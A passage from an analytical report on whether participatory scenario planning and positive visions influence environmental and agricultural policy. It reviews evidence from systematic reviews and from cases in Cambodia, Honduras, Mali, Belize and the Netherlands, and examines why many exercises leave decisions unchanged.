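A contribution to a plan does not mean that the exercise changed a decision. It is the third of the five levels, and the evidence for it is the researchers' own account. The managers may have used the scenarios to illustrate choices they had already made, or written a good plan that nobody funded. Durrant and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to know how useful scenarios are for restoration planning. They suggest asking the study teams and decision-makers, which would be more informative than another literature search.

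Durrant and colleagues also cite a broader study of public participation by Newig and colleagues (2023), who analysed 305 cases of environmental decision-making. The strongest predictor of good results was how far participants could shape the decision. This is encouraging for participation, but few of the restoration exercises seem to have given participants that much influence. Durrant and colleagues divided the scenario process into six stages, from setting objectives to spreading the results, and found that participants took part in two on average. Participants helped to create the scenarios in 83 cases, but helped to spread the results in only eight.

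### Two out of seventeen

Oteros-Rozas and colleagues had better information about each exercise because they had run the exercises themselves. Their review covers 23 local cases in 17 countries that ended between 2003 and 2014. The lead researchers answered a 75-question survey about their own projects. The team found the cases through a conference and their colleagues, and chose them for variety, so the sample does not represent the whole field.

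Only three of the 23 exercises had a formal evaluation. (The paper also gives a figure of 15, which seems to include less formal efforts such as interviews and questionnaires.) All three reported strong evidence of effects within a year. Of the other 20, two reported strong evidence, four moderate, 12 weak and two none.

Seventeen of the projects had ended more than a year earlier, long enough to look for lasting impacts. Two, both formally evaluated, reported strong evidence of such impacts. The other 15 had no formal evaluation and reported no evidence.

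Elsewhere, Oteros-Rozas and colleagues write that seven cases had strong evidence of short-term or long-term effects, and that five of these were formally evaluated. The second figure can't be right if there were only three formal evaluations. The appendix points to five distinct cases, and the total of seven appears to count two of them twice.

The researchers suggest that the other projects might also have found larger effects if they had evaluated their work properly. This is plausible, because teams have to look for effects such as a changed budget to find them, and 11 of the 23 teams said they lacked the time, staff or money to monitor what happened.

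But the two successes are weak grounds for optimism about the other 15. Both came from the same researchers, working in Indonesia and Papua New Guinea. According to Goodspeed, their project continued after the scenario workshops, working on policies and putting adaptation measures into practice, so it is hard to say how much of the impact came from the scenarios. Researchers with the money and patience for such follow-up are more likely to change something, and also more likely to pay for an evaluation. Two of the 17 projects (12%) had strong evidence of lasting impact, but the share that had such an impact may be larger.

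The other cases were not necessarily failures, since only nine of the 23 teams said their main reason for using scenarios was to help local people make decisions. Six mainly wanted people to learn from each other, five wanted to add local views to a research project, and three wanted to raise awareness. The teams reported doing better on those aims. Thirteen named social learning as a strength of the exercise and 11 named new partnerships. Nine named policy relevance, but an exercise can be relevant to a policy without changing it.

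### Mountains, the Arctic and the newest reviews

Thorn and colleagues screened 1,989 studies and kept 42 on mountain regions in 39 countries. The organisers mostly wanted to build cooperation, encourage learning and support decisions, but they often failed to involve enough of the people meant to use the results. According to *Scenario planning for climate adaptation and management*, the University of Michigan synthesis, none of the 42 projects both monitored and evaluated its effects. Some informal evaluations, however, found short-term and long-term effects.

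The Michigan researchers also describe a review of 43 Arctic exercises by Flynn and colleagues (2018), which doesn't report how often the results were used. Flynn and colleagues scored each exercise against six recommended steps, which did not include checking the results afterwards. In most exercises, participants identified ways to adapt to climate change, but most exercises ended before anyone had rated the options. A council would have received a list of options without knowing which ones the participants thought most important.

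The synthesis combines these two reviews with the one by Oteros-Rozas and colleagues and a fourth that covers four African cases, only two of them participatory. For the fourth review, the reviewers followed up after a year, which is unusual, but they sent their questionnaire to local researchers and apparently not to the participants, who would have known whether they had used the scenarios.

Together the four reviews cover at most 112 cases. The Michigan researchers conclude that social learning is a common result, and that the evidence on sustained effects such as policy change is inconclusive. Their synthesis adds less than it seems to, because the original projects never did the follow-ups needed to measure those effects. It also leaves out reviews that had not been peer reviewed, which is a sensible way to keep standards up but could exclude evaluations commissioned by ministries, and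 those might show what the ministries did.

The effectiveness of participatory scenario planning is still "underexplored", according to a more recent review of 46 papers, *Emerging lessons on how participatory scenario planning can support sustainable land management* (Pusingha, Marchant and colleagues, 2026). The review recommends, among other things, involving decision-makers early and revising the pathways regularly.

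Governments have occasionally worked backwards from policies, asking whether studies of the future had influenced them. The European Environment Agency (2011) did this for 12 EU countries in a three-year project and describes several successes. These show that such studies can influence policy, but estimating how often they do would also require knowing about the studies that officials ignored.

Some evaluators have responded by changing what they look for. Foresight4Food (2026), in a guide to good foresight with an emphasis on Africa, recommends that evaluators look at learning, adaptation, influence on institutions and "contribution to change", and give less weight to whether the predictions came true. An evaluator looking for a contribution asks whether the exercise was one of several causes, and might read drafts of a plan and interview the people who wrote it. This is more realistic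 than trying to prove that one workshop changed a law. But the standard has to be applied with some care, because organizers can claim that almost any workshop contributed something to almost any later decision.

### How much of this concerns positive visions?

Most of the evidence is about other kinds of scenario. In the restoration map, 52 cases were exploratory and 49 screened policies by forecasting the effects of particular measures. That leaves five to ten cases of any other kind, depending on whether the total is the 106 publications or the 111 case studies in them. Researchers worked forwards from the present in nearly all cases (104). In the review by Oteros-Rozas and colleagues, participants worked backwards from a desired future in only seven of the 23 cases.

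The 18% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that a positive vision reaches a plan. A study that screens policies starts close to a decision, because somebody is already considering the measures. A water authority can also use an exploratory scenario without agreeing that the future it describes is desirable. To use a positive vision, the authority has to adopt an aim, and aims usually have opponents, which could make uptake rarer. On the other hand, an agency with money but no clear purpose might welcome a vision more than another set of uncertainties. The reviews include too few visions to show which effect is stronger.

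The categories are not clearly separate. Restoration is already a goal, so an exploratory study of a damaged forest may include one future that every participant prefers. Oteros-Rozas and colleagues saw this in their own cases. Most teams described their work as exploratory, but 15 produced four scenarios that typically ranged from a best future to business as usual, and many of the titles made it obvious which one people were supposed to prefer. Positive visions, as one scenario in a set of four, may therefore have influenced more plans than the classification suggests. The published totals count the effects of the whole set, so they cannot show whether the hopeful scenario made a difference.

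## What happened in the cases that were followed up?

Unlike the reviews, which count plans, a few closely documented cases can show how a scenario got into a plan or what became of the plan afterwards. In Honduras, the agriculture ministry changed parts of a strategy after a scenario workshop. In Cambodia, officials used scenarios to set priorities for a farming plan that then received almost no money. A year after a workshop in Mali, nearly everyone the evaluators interviewed had made or renewed contacts, but no policy had changed. In the Netherlands, a researcher went back to three backcasting projects after seven to ten years and found that such projects sometimes lead to a lot of further work.

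### Seven countries, or eight

The Honduran, Cambodian and Malian cases were part of CCAFS, the research programme on climate change, agriculture and food security that supported the Latin American crash-tests. CCAFS began its scenario work in 2010. By 2014 more than 240 organisations had taken part, including ministries, farmers' groups, investors and the media, according to CCAFS's *Regional Scenarios to Guide Policies, Investments and Institutional Change* (2014). The teams first built scenarios for a region, then adapted them to a country whose government needed to write a plan.

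CCAFS's *National climate, agriculture and socio-economic development policies and plans* reports that this work is informing policies in seven countries, but lists eight: Honduras, Cambodia, Bangladesh, Tanzania, Uganda, Burkina Faso, Colombia and Ghana. The miscount matters less than the vagueness of "informing", which could mean anything from a rewritten objective to a meeting with officials that changed nothing. Colombia is on the list, yet Veeger and colleagues, in their guide to crash-testing, rate the impact on the Colombian plan as low.

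The guide rates five Latin American cases. Honduras, Costa Rica and a regional strategy for Central America get a high rating, and Peru and Colombia a low one. In the three successful cases, the ministry or council in charge of the policy initiated the process, and preparations lasted three to six months. In Peru and Colombia, CCAFS and a UN conservation centre initiated it, and preparations lasted one month. Five cases are weak evidence, especially since the person who coordinated the workshops helped to rate them. A ministry that asks for advice is also more likely to take it, whatever method produced the advice.

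In 2015, Costa Rican officials were preparing a national climate pledge and wanted deeper emission cuts than their cost estimates could justify. A two-day scenario workshop helped them confirm that people from the main polluting sectors were willing to take significant steps. This was useful to them, but they had wanted the deeper cuts before the workshop began.

In an external evaluation of the CCAFS work, *The CCAFS Regional Scenarios Programme*, Carey (2014) judged the methods well developed and capable of meeting the programme's demanding targets. Carey warned that nobody can force people to use scenarios, but thought the signs were "very positive" that they would. This is evidence that the programme was well designed to influence policy. But the evaluation came out in January 2014, five months before the Cambodian plan and eleven months before the Honduran strategy, so it is not evidence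 that the programme had influenced policy in either country.

### Cambodia: a plan without a budget

The Cambodian work began at a regional workshop in Ha Long Bay, Vietnam, at the end of 2013. Sixty-five people from Cambodia, Vietnam and Laos, including officials, researchers and businesspeople, contributed to a set of scenarios for Southeast Asia (CCAFS, 2015). Cambodia's agriculture ministry took part and wanted to use the scenarios to set priorities in its climate plan for 2014 to 2018. Over the next nine months, the CCAFS team helped the ministry work out what the regional scenarios meant for Cambodia and which measures should come first.

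To show that the scenarios influenced the plan, which is dated June 2014, CCAFS's *Future scenario development now part of Cambodia's Action Plan for Agriculture* quotes a line from it about developing and using combined socio-economic and climate scenarios with land-use models. The clearest evidence of influence is therefore a commitment to do more scenario work. Officials evidently valued the method, but the line doesn't show which farming measures they would have left out or ranked lower without the scenarios. *Cross-post from CCAFS*, published by IFPRI, the food policy institute that supplied one of the models, makes the larger claim that the plan included priorities guided by the scenarios and set aside money for key practices.

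The dates are another reason for doubt. Nine months from the end of 2013 runs past June 2014, the date on the plan, so some of the joint work on priorities probably happened later. Ballard's *CCAFS scenarios process informs Cambodia's climate action plans* dates the national scenario work to 2017, which would be far too late to have shaped the original text. The 2017 date is probably a mistake, since CCAFS was already describing the work in 2015.

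The plan did contain checkable targets. UNEP's *Climate Change Priorities Action Plan for Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries Sector 2014-2018*, an entry in a database of environmental law, includes a rise in farm output to 36.8 million tons and 3% annual growth in livestock production. CCAFS listed further expected outcomes, such as advice for five million farmers and the restoration of 10,000 hectares of forest. These were hopes for what the plan would achieve if the ministry carried it out.

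For the most part the ministry could not. Un (2018), in *Review of Implementation Challenges Posed by the Climate Change Action Plan 2014-2018*, a study for the Parliamentary Institute of Cambodia, compared the plans of three ministries:

| Ministry | Projects | Estimated cost | Fully funded by 2016 | Partly funded by 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 17 | $27.7 million | 8 | 4 |
| Agriculture, forestry and fisheries | 29 | $187.6 million | 0 | 1 |
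| Water resources and meteorology | 16 | $272.5 million | 0 | 1 |

The agriculture ministry had found about $450,000, roughly a quarter of one per cent of what it needed. The scenario work is hardly to blame, because the water ministry did no better. The environment ministry did much better, but its plan was far cheaper. The scenarios may have contributed to the agriculture plan in other ways, but they did not help the ministry pay for it.

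Un's figures stop in 2016, halfway through the plan. Garcia and Chey (2019) used documents and interviews to review a longer period for the government in *Mid term review of Cambodia Climate Change Strategic Plan 2014-2023*. They found that ministries had carried out very little of their climate action plans, for lack of both funding and ownership. Some climate money reached the ministries' sectors, but it usually went to things that were not in the plans, so more money alone might not have been enough. Garcia and Chey also found other progress, including roads and other infrastructure built to withstand climate change, and better understanding of the problem. They covered all the ministries together, so none of this progress can be traced to the scenarios.

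The plan had little more success in parliament. Ballard reports that Rathana Peou, CCAFS's coordinator for Southeast Asia, checked whether members had given the plan's policies a legal basis and found that they had not done so for several of them. Members told her that they thought the plan was important, but that they were extremely busy and it was competing with many other national plans. According to Garcia and Chey, the environmental code that was supposed to make climate policy legally binding was still a draft in 2019.

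Peou's check deserves credit, since few programmes go back to see whether a success they announced became law. CCAFS responded by helping the Parliamentary Institute train people in climate policy and by putting members of parliament in touch with possible funders such as the European Union. Peou also obtained three years of funding from the agriculture ministry to use the scenarios with local farmers, even though most of the ministry's planned projects had no money.

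### Honduras: a strategy with visible changes

The Honduran case is better evidence that a workshop changed a text. According to CCAFS, participants at the Choluteca workshop in September 2014 found that the ministry's draft adaptation strategy focused too much on the shrimp industry and lacked long-term measures. They wanted it to cover other livelihoods, such as cattle and poultry. They also wanted land-use planning to keep the most fertile land for farming, because towns spread rapidly in several of the scenarios.

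Within two weeks, the officials who had helped run the workshop had discussed the recommendations and chosen the most important, which they took to the board that made the final decisions. The strategy gained a new objective on adaptation measures. It also gained land-use planning, the information system for extreme weather, and training for farmers in subjects such as irrigation and hardier seeds. The government approved the final version in 2016.

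There is fairly good evidence that the workshop led to these changes. They are specific, they followed quickly, and some of the people who selected them had attended. The land-use proposal also follows from something that happened in the scenarios. Without the scenarios, participants might not have thought to protect farmland from towns that had not yet grown.

But the ministry had plenty of other advice. *Anticipatory climate governance in Central America* (Veeger, Muiderman and Vervoort, 2021) reconstructed the process from documents and from interviews with people on both the scenario side and the policy side. The officials also drew on global and national climate projections and several vulnerability studies, held two other workshops and had seven consultants. The credits in the Secretaría de Agricultura y Ganadería's *Estrategia Nacional de Adaptación al Cambio Climático para el Sector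 Agroalimentario* (December 2014) list an international adviser as responsible for the chapter on objectives. They list the European Union and the German government as funders, but not CCAFS. Adding adaptation measures was an obvious suggestion for an adaptation strategy, and any of these advisers could have made it.

It is also unclear how much the scenarios mattered compared with simply bringing the participants together. According to Veeger and colleagues, the officials held the exercise mainly to get criticism from people in the regions, so that a policy written by experts would be useful to farmers. An ordinary consultation might also have produced the complaint about shrimp.

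It is harder to tell what happened after approval. The 2014 text includes an indicative work plan for 2015 and a proposal for a new climate unit in the ministry, so the planning had covered who would do the work. CCAFS staff expected the ministry to start at the beginning of 2015, but approval took until the following year. Veeger and colleagues report no spending or legislation resulting from the changes. Ministry officials took part in another scenario workshop in November 2018, about farming in the country's dry corridor. In July 2019, one policymaker asked interviewers how Honduras could address the future when it had not yet dealt with the present.

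Veeger and colleagues examined 12 climate policies and 13 studies of the future from Central America and found that the documents seldom explained how the studies had affected decisions. All 12 policies relied on some method of looking ahead, usually climate models. Three also used participatory or other qualitative foresight methods alongside the models.

In Belize City, which was not a CCAFS project, a positive vision did come before substantial funding. Planners there mapped six ways the city could use its land up to 2030, some attractive and some not. They combined two that seemed both desirable and affordable into a vision, which the city council used in its masterplan. Veeger and colleagues attribute a $10 million loan for flood protection to that plan. But the lender, the Inter-American Development Bank, had been involved in the planning from the start, so it may well have lent the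 money anyway.

### Mali: what 26 people remembered after a year

In August 2015, CCAFS held a two-day workshop in Koutiala, a cotton and grain district in southern Mali. The 38 participants came from three districts and included farmers, village leaders, journalists, local officials and advisers who work with farmers. They discussed what farming should look like in 2030 to support food security and livelihoods under climate change. Then they built four scenarios for Koutiala.

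*Can scenario planning catalyse transformational change?* (Totin, Butler and colleagues) reports what participants said 12 months later. The evaluators interviewed 26 of the 38 participants for about 25 minutes each, in French or Bambara. Of the other 12, nine had moved away, two were busy and one had died. The evaluators looked for four effects that researchers often claim scenario workshops have.

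| Effect | People reporting it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New or stronger contacts | 24 (92%) | An adviser and a journalist began making radio items about farming methods |
| Learning from other kinds of people | 17 (65%) | A farmer started using a mobile weather service he had heard about from an official |
| Changed practice | 16 (62%) | A farmer now plants fast-maturing varieties when the rains are late |
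| Understanding how problems connect | 4 (15%) | An adviser saw why farmers could not always follow his recommendations |

The result on contacts is the most convincing. Even if none of the 12 missing people had made or strengthened a contact, the share who did would still be 63%. Some of the stories are also too specific to be mere politeness. For example, two days in the same room helped a village leader and an adviser settle a quarrel over land. But some participants complained that they had not been able to stay in touch, and the contacts were all local. A farmer could get to know a district official, but nobody from the national government was there.

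Totin and colleagues had hoped for new and fundamental changes in practice, and they regard the change as limited, although 62% of the interviewees reported some. Ten of the 16 people who reported a change said they now planned ahead and tried to anticipate problems. Five farmers said they had started planting trees, recycling household waste or persuading neighbours to cut down fewer trees, but other projects in the district had been promoting recycling for years. Two people reported slightly larger changes. A member of an artists' association said the workshop had partly inspired its committee to increase the number of local people in its core team from eight to 15. A district council representative said the workshop had helped him prioritise spending on climate information for local radio. The evaluators counted both as changes in practice and found no change in policy.

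Only four interviewees reported understanding how problems connect, which may reflect schooling more than the scenarios. These four were the only interviewees who had studied beyond secondary school. Totin and colleagues suggest that others may have gained the same understanding without being able to put it into words. They also think two days is usually too short to learn to think this way.

The evaluators offer two main explanations for the lack of policy change. The workshop included no national officials, who had taken part in the earlier regional stage, and it was a single event. They point to work in Indonesia which concluded that getting climate change into development planning takes five to ten years and many activities besides scenarios. On this view, the contacts and learning in Koutiala were a foundation for later change. That prediction may be right, but one could make it about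 almost any friendly meeting. The programme team did later use the results to tell members of Mali's parliament about farmers' problems.

The study had no comparison group, and the evaluators came from the programme that ran the workshop. They asked people what they now did differently because of the workshop, wording that could encourage people to overstate its effect. Most of these flaws would tend to make the workshop look better than it was, which makes the finding of no policy change more believable. However, a year may have been too short for policy to change.

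### Dutch backcasting after seven to ten years

Earlier researchers had studied what people learned from Dutch backcasting projects soon after they ended, and one had looked at their effects after three years. Seven to ten years after three projects ended, Quist interviewed people about what had followed from them. All three projects began with a sustainable future that participants wanted, and they dealt with alternatives to meat, household nutrition and the use of rural land for several purposes at once.

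Quist found that backcasting projects can lead to substantial further activity, but they don't do so automatically. When activity followed, it took place in what innovation researchers call niches, small areas where people can develop a new practice before it has to compete with the established one. A niche might be a university research group or a few companies working on a new product. Quist found such activity in research, business, government and public life. None of it transformed the food system, but that would have been a lot to expect within ten years.

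The two food projects make the most useful comparison. Novel Protein Foods, which studied alternatives to meat, was part of a Dutch programme for sustainable technology. The nutrition study was part of Sustainable Households, an international project on making eating, housing and clothing care more sustainable.

Quist explains the uneven follow-up mainly in terms of networks. Further work happened when a group of people and organisations found enough resources for it, and conditions inside and outside the original project affected whether they could. A project on meat alternatives has an advantage because a food company can develop and sell a new product, and a university can apply for a grant to study plant proteins. Changing how households shop, cook and eat might do as much good, but it is harder to say which organisation would pay for the next step. Novel Protein Foods also belonged to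 a programme whose purpose was to develop technology, so further research was a natural continuation. These differences probably explain much of the uneven follow-up, although chance and timing may also have played a part.

Quist also found that the visions remained useful after the projects ended, giving people a shared direction without anyone having to manage them. For example, a laboratory improving the texture of a meat substitute and a ministry writing a food policy could both work towards a diet with less meat, even if they never met. The visions stayed recognisable but were flexible enough to change as people joined and left the networks. A usable vision needs this kind of revision, although here it seems to have happened informally.

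Quist was partly evaluating his own work, since he had worked on the meat project and had run the nutrition study himself. His involvement probably helped him find the right people to interview, and he did not conclude that backcasting always succeeds. A larger problem is that many other things could have caused the outcomes over ten years. Companies might have developed meat substitutes anyway as demand grew, and with only three projects and no comparison group, we can't tell how many would have done so.

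### How strong is each claim?

Only the Dutch projects and Belize City were clearly about positive visions. Honduras was a policy test, and Cambodia was close to one, because officials used exploratory scenarios to choose priorities for a plan they were already preparing. Koutiala falls in between, because its question was what farming should become but its scenarios explored what might happen. The best evidence of a changed official text therefore comes from a policy test, while the evidence for the visions is better on work that continued for years outside government plans.

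| Case | Type | Claimed effect | Evidence | Strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia, 2013–14 | Close to a policy test | Scenarios guided the priorities in a national farming plan | A line in the plan and the programme's own accounts; later reviews found little funding or implementation | Weak to moderate for the text; none for laws or budgets |
| Honduras, 2014 | Policy test | New objective and several additions to a national strategy | Accounts by the organisers, and interviews on both sides | Fairly strong for the text; unknown for spending |
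| Belize City, from 2010 | Positive vision | City masterplan and a $10 million loan | Documents and interviews | Moderate for the plan; weak for the loan, because the lender was already involved |
| Koutiala, Mali, 2015 | Exploratory, with a question about a desired future | Contacts, learning and changed practice | 26 interviews after 12 months, with no comparison group | Fairly strong for contacts; moderate for learning; weak for practice; no policy effect found |
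| Dutch backcasting, 1990s | Positive vision | Continued work in research, business, government and public life | Interviews and case studies after seven to ten years, by a researcher who had worked on two of the projects | Moderate for giving direction; weak for how much would have happened anyway |

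## Why do many exercises leave decisions unchanged?

In Honduras, officials who had attended the workshop added its recommendations to a strategy that was still being drafted. Many exercises involve no such officials or come at the wrong time. Better workshop methods would do little to help these exercises, because most of the obstacles come from how governments write policies and how funders pay for projects.

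### One open policy and two closed ones

One CCAFS project used scenarios to stress-test policies in both Tanzania and Uganda. *Scenario guided policy planning* (Muchunguzi, Ampaire and colleagues, 2016) compares the first review in each country.

In Tanzania, at the launch of a climate change network, the Director of Environment in the Vice President's office invited its members to help with an ongoing review of the 1997 National Environment Policy. The project then held a series of workshops with officials from many ministries and researchers from several universities.

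In Uganda, the organisers had planned to review the irrigation policy, but late in the preparations they learned that it had gone to senior management and was no longer available. The agriculture ministry suggested two other documents, a framework for farm mechanisation and the national agriculture policy, which it had already launched. *Scenario-guided policy planning in Uganda* (Rutting, Tumuhereze and colleagues, 2016) describes both as "dormant", because nobody was writing or revising them. The late change also left little time to invite anyone beyond two ministries and a few research institutes. Participants liked the exercise and proposed using the results in later strategies for carrying out the policies, but those strategies had no date.

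The obvious remedy is to work on a document that officials are already writing, as the Ugandan team soon did. In November 2015, CCAFS researchers joined a two-day meeting in Kampala on a draft five-year agriculture plan. NGOs and businesses tested the draft against four scenarios. For a future in which young people leave the land and public money is short, they proposed incentives for young farmers and a larger role for companies in planning agricultural research. They then sent the ministry a position paper. Rutting and colleagues do not report whether the ministry used it.

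Good timing was not enough in Tanzania either. A consulting firm was in charge of revising the policy, so the organisers had to make sure the participants' ideas reached it. The recommendations also seemed too specific for a national policy. One would have changed the Land Act to give landholders a deadline, such as two years, to start developing their land. By December 2016 the final draft was circulating. The organisers did not know how many recommendations would survive, and they planned to work them into the implementation strategy instead.

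This is a problem for anyone who wants a usable vision, because a usable vision has to be specific. Muchunguzi and colleagues suggest putting a policy expert in every group to help with the wording, but they acknowledge that vaguer statements would weaken what the policy does about climate change. It may be better to sort the recommendations by where each one should go. The general aim could go into the policy, and the two-year deadline could go to whoever drafts the land law.

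An exercise that works only on open policies can't easily raise a subject officials would rather leave alone, because officials decide which policies to open. Rutting and colleagues propose that ministry planning departments require a scenario review before they approve any plan. This would deal with the timing, but officials could easily turn the review into a formality.

### Nobody has to reply

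A company that commissions scenarios usually has a board that can act on them, but in government it is often unclear who the client is. The European Environment Agency's 2009 review attributes this to environmental problems cutting across ministries with different aims. If a workshop recommends paying farmers to store floodwater on their fields, the agriculture, water and finance ministries can each treat the idea as another ministry's job. The review also warns that long-term thinking cannot fix an institution driven by short-term concerns.

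Even officials who use scenarios may not use them as the organisers intended. In one survey of Dutch government departments and related research institutes, more than 90% of respondents said they used scenarios. But Dammers and colleagues describe officials who consider several futures while preparing a policy and only one or two when they decide. Most cost-benefit analyses of Dutch motorway extensions, for instance, presented only the scenario with the most traffic growth, which makes a new road look more urgent. Officials sometimes also commission a scenario study to postpone a choice. A ministry's enthusiasm for a workshop is therefore weak evidence that it will act on the results.

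Other officials don't want outsiders involved at all. According to Rutting and colleagues, Ugandan civil servants treated their draft policies as "sacred" and guarded them from anyone they saw as an intruder. Muchunguzi and colleagues add that officials who don't trust a partner regard a request to take part as "meddling in their business". Both teams recommend involving the responsible officials well before the review, so that they see it as partly their own. Both were describing their own project and had a reason to present it favourably, so their admissions about what went wrong are fairly credible.

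Positive visions may have an advantage here. Dammers and colleagues observe that policymakers mainly want to shape the future, and that scenarios can frustrate them by showing futures they dislike or cannot prevent. A vision of a better future gives them something to work towards. But policymakers tend to ignore ideas that conflict with their values and views, so this advantage may disappear when a vision requires them to change direction.

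The best remedy is probably to get a commitment before the workshop. A minister can back a study publicly, as the Dutch minister Nijpels did with a national environmental assessment in 1988. A written promise from the ministry to answer every recommendation by a set date and explain any rejections would be stronger. Even rejections can be useful because, as Dammers and colleagues point out, officials who argue against a scenario have to explain what they want instead. The European Environment Agency also describes a proposal for independent watchdogs that would report on how governments respond to studies of the future.

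Some evidence suggests that commitments help. Newig, Kochskämper and colleagues (2017), in *Can participation improve environmental governance?*, compared three cases of participation in water management. The most effective plans and the best implementation came from the process with good facilitation, two-way dialogue and voluntary promises by stakeholders to act. But one successful case cannot show which of these features mattered most, and a promise from a farmers' group is different from one from a ministry.

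Researchers know little about which remedies work best. In 2009 Volkery and Ribeiro called for more systematic learning from good practice. Andersen, Hansen and Selin (2021), in *Stakeholder inclusion in scenario planning*, reviewed 30 articles on European projects and noted that many such projects are scarcely tracked in the academic literature. They also write that involving stakeholders is crucial for influencing decisions. Their review can't test that claim, because they selected articles that described participation in detail and had no comparison group of projects without participation.

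### After the workshop

A policy can go through many drafts after a workshop, and someone has to defend the recommendations in each one. Ugandan policies pass through several stages of approval. Rutting and colleagues report that in most cases the process was so slow that the experts gradually stopped taking part, and officials then dropped the scenarios and returned to their usual methods. The workshop in Mali was a single event without national officials, and it changed no policy.

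Dammers and colleagues recommend informal meetings every few months for one or two years, before or alongside the formal decisions. Some participants should be managers or advisers who can take ideas back to their organisations and tell the group what happened to those ideas. This is sensible, but it takes a lot of senior people's time, and the recommendation is based on experience rather than on a comparison with single workshops.

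Local exercises are also hard for a national ministry to use, because it needs to know whether what people want in one district would suit the others. Dammers and colleagues consider studies of limited use at any level above the one they were made for. Applying national results locally is easier, though researchers still had to adapt a set of national nature scenarios before the Dutch province of Drenthe could use them for its own vision. Organisers could hold similar workshops in several districts, compare the results and invite national officials to the comparison. Participants in the first Ugandan review wanted a permanent body under the prime minister's office to connect national and local work on climate and food. A local workshop could instead concentrate on what a district council has the power to do, and then it may not need the ministry.

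Funding often runs out before this follow-up is done. A grant might pay for a workshop and a report, while the policy takes another two years to pass. *Criteria to Assess High-Quality Food Systems Foresight in Africa* (2026), a guide by the Forum for Agricultural Research in Africa and Foresight4Food, reports that international development bodies and research organisations fund the vast majority of such work on the continent. This makes it harder for African governments to own the results and fit them into their policy cycles. The guide recommends that organisers secure adequate resources, embed the work in institutions and plan the evaluation from the start. Funders could also set aside part of the grant for work after the workshop.

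Government funding would solve some of these problems but could create another. Dammers and colleagues report that clients who commission cost-benefit analyses sometimes press the researchers to make choices that favour a particular result. A ministry that pays for a vision might do the same, so it would be sensible for someone else to fund at least the evaluation.

Finally, even an approved plan has to compete with others, as Cambodia's farming plan did in parliament. Workshops can make this worse by leaving out the people who would have to find the money. The first Ugandan review recommended that the government spend more on agriculture, which is easy for agriculture and environment officials to agree on. The participant lists for the first reviews in Tanzania and Uganda do not include a finance ministry. A finance official could have asked which other spending the participants would cut.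 Organisers can also improve a plan's chances by costing the measures, choosing the few that matter most and attaching them to a programme that already has a budget.

### Does it help to give participants more power?

The largest body of evidence on this question is about public participation in general. Newig, Jager and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in participatory environmental governance*, used 307 published cases of environmental decision-making in 22 Western democracies, ranging from ordinary administrative decisions to close collaboration. Three trained readers scored several features of each case, including how far the process was designed to let participants develop and determine the decision. They also scored the decision itself from −4 (close to the worst possible result for the environment) to 4 (close to the best), with 0 for business as usual.

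Participants with more power tended to produce decisions that were better for the environment. With other factors held equal, a case one standard deviation higher on power scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on the environmental scale. Trust and willingness to cooperate had similar effects. In the group's 2023 study, which Durrant and colleagues cite, power remained the most stable predictor even after the researchers controlled for the goals of the agency in charge, since a green agency might both share more power and write greener plans. The participants' own environmental views were another strong predictor. For health issues such as noise and pollution, CORDIS, the EU's research information service, lists power among the main predictors, along with how well citizens and health concerns were represented.

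The "outcome" in these results is the content of a plan, permit or agreement, which officials may never have carried out. Challies, Newig and colleagues, in a conference paper on the same research, note that few studies have examined whether decisions made with participants inform policy and lead to action. The cases come from richer democracies, and researchers had found them interesting enough to publish. Most importantly, the analysis covers public participation of all kinds, so it does not measure how well scenario workshops in particular work.

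Still, the finding suggests why so many workshops have little effect. Participants who help write a decision can put their ideas into it directly, but most scenario exercises are only advisory. Organisers can seldom change that because someone else has the power to decide. They can, however, ask a council or ministry to let participants decide a defined part of a plan, such as how to spend a small restoration fund.

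The 2019 study also found that longer processes were associated with more learning among participants, but not with greener decisions or more use of participants' knowledge in the decision. After controlling for how well the process was structured, more intensive communication was associated with less use of that knowledge. Structured methods, including professional facilitation, were associated with greater use of it. Holding more meetings is therefore likely to help only if they are well organised and connected to a decision.

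### Are learning and agenda-setting enough?

Many organisers would say that policy change is the wrong standard, because an exercise can teach people something or put a neglected subject on the agenda without it. The Dutch backcasting visions, for example, guided companies and researchers without becoming official plans. Counting policy changes would also miss cases where officials learn from an exercise and decide, for good reasons, to keep a policy as it is.

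This defence is reasonable if organisers state these aims in advance, but less convincing if they mention learning only after a ministry has ignored their recommendations. Researchers can also test the common claim that learning leads to better decisions later.

Newig and colleagues tested a version of this claim with their 307 cases. They distinguished three kinds of learning: open discussion in which people exchange reasons, growth in participants' knowledge and skills, and the use of new knowledge in the decision. Participants learned more than the decisions reflected. On a scale from 0 to 4, the first two kinds averaged about 1.7, while the use of new knowledge averaged only 1.1. Cases with more open discussion and more use of new knowledge had greener decisions. But none of the three kinds of learning had a statistically significant effect once the researchers accounted for power, trust,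 cooperation and other features of the process.

The result surprised the researchers, but they do not conclude that learning is worthless. It may be good in itself, or it may help later, when people carry out the decision. The analysis may also understate its effect, because the measure of trust includes trust gained during the process. If people learn about each other, trust each other more and then make a better decision, the improvement is counted as an effect of trust. This is only a possibility, so organisers who claim that learning improves decisions still need evidence.

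Asking participants whether an exercise worked is not enough to establish that it did. *How do environmental governance processes shape evaluation of outcomes by stakeholders?* (Plummer, Dzyundzyak and colleagues, 2017) studied people involved in four UNESCO biosphere reserves. Those who took part in more activities rated the process more highly and, in turn, gave the outcomes better ratings. Learning seemed to explain this more than collaboration did. However, the same people rated both the process and the outcomes, so those who enjoyed learning about a reserve may well have rated its outcomes too generously.

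The table sets out stronger evidence for three indirect effects, again using an imaginary floodplain workshop.

| Claimed effect | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned | They say so at the end of the day | A year later, they handle a new flooding problem better than people who applied for a place and lost a draw |
| The subject reached the agenda | The council discusses storing floodwater on fields | Earlier minutes never mention the idea, a participant introduces it, and similar councils without a workshop do not take it up |
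| New contacts led to action | Participants still phone each other | In the next flood, they agree on what to do faster than people in neighbouring districts, and can say which contacts made the difference |

Newig and colleagues recommend causal process tracing, which means following a single case step by step and checking whether each supposed cause left evidence. For the floodplain, a researcher would look for an idea that was unusual before the workshop and follow it through emails, drafts and interviews. This works best if the organisers write down beforehand who they expect to do what, and by when. If none of it has happened after five years, they should count that as evidence against the indirect effect.

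They should also compare the workshop with simpler ways of producing the same effect. If a guided walk along the river would teach the farmer and the water manager just as much about each other's problems, that learning would not by itself justify three days of building scenarios.

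## How can the workshop distort the vision?

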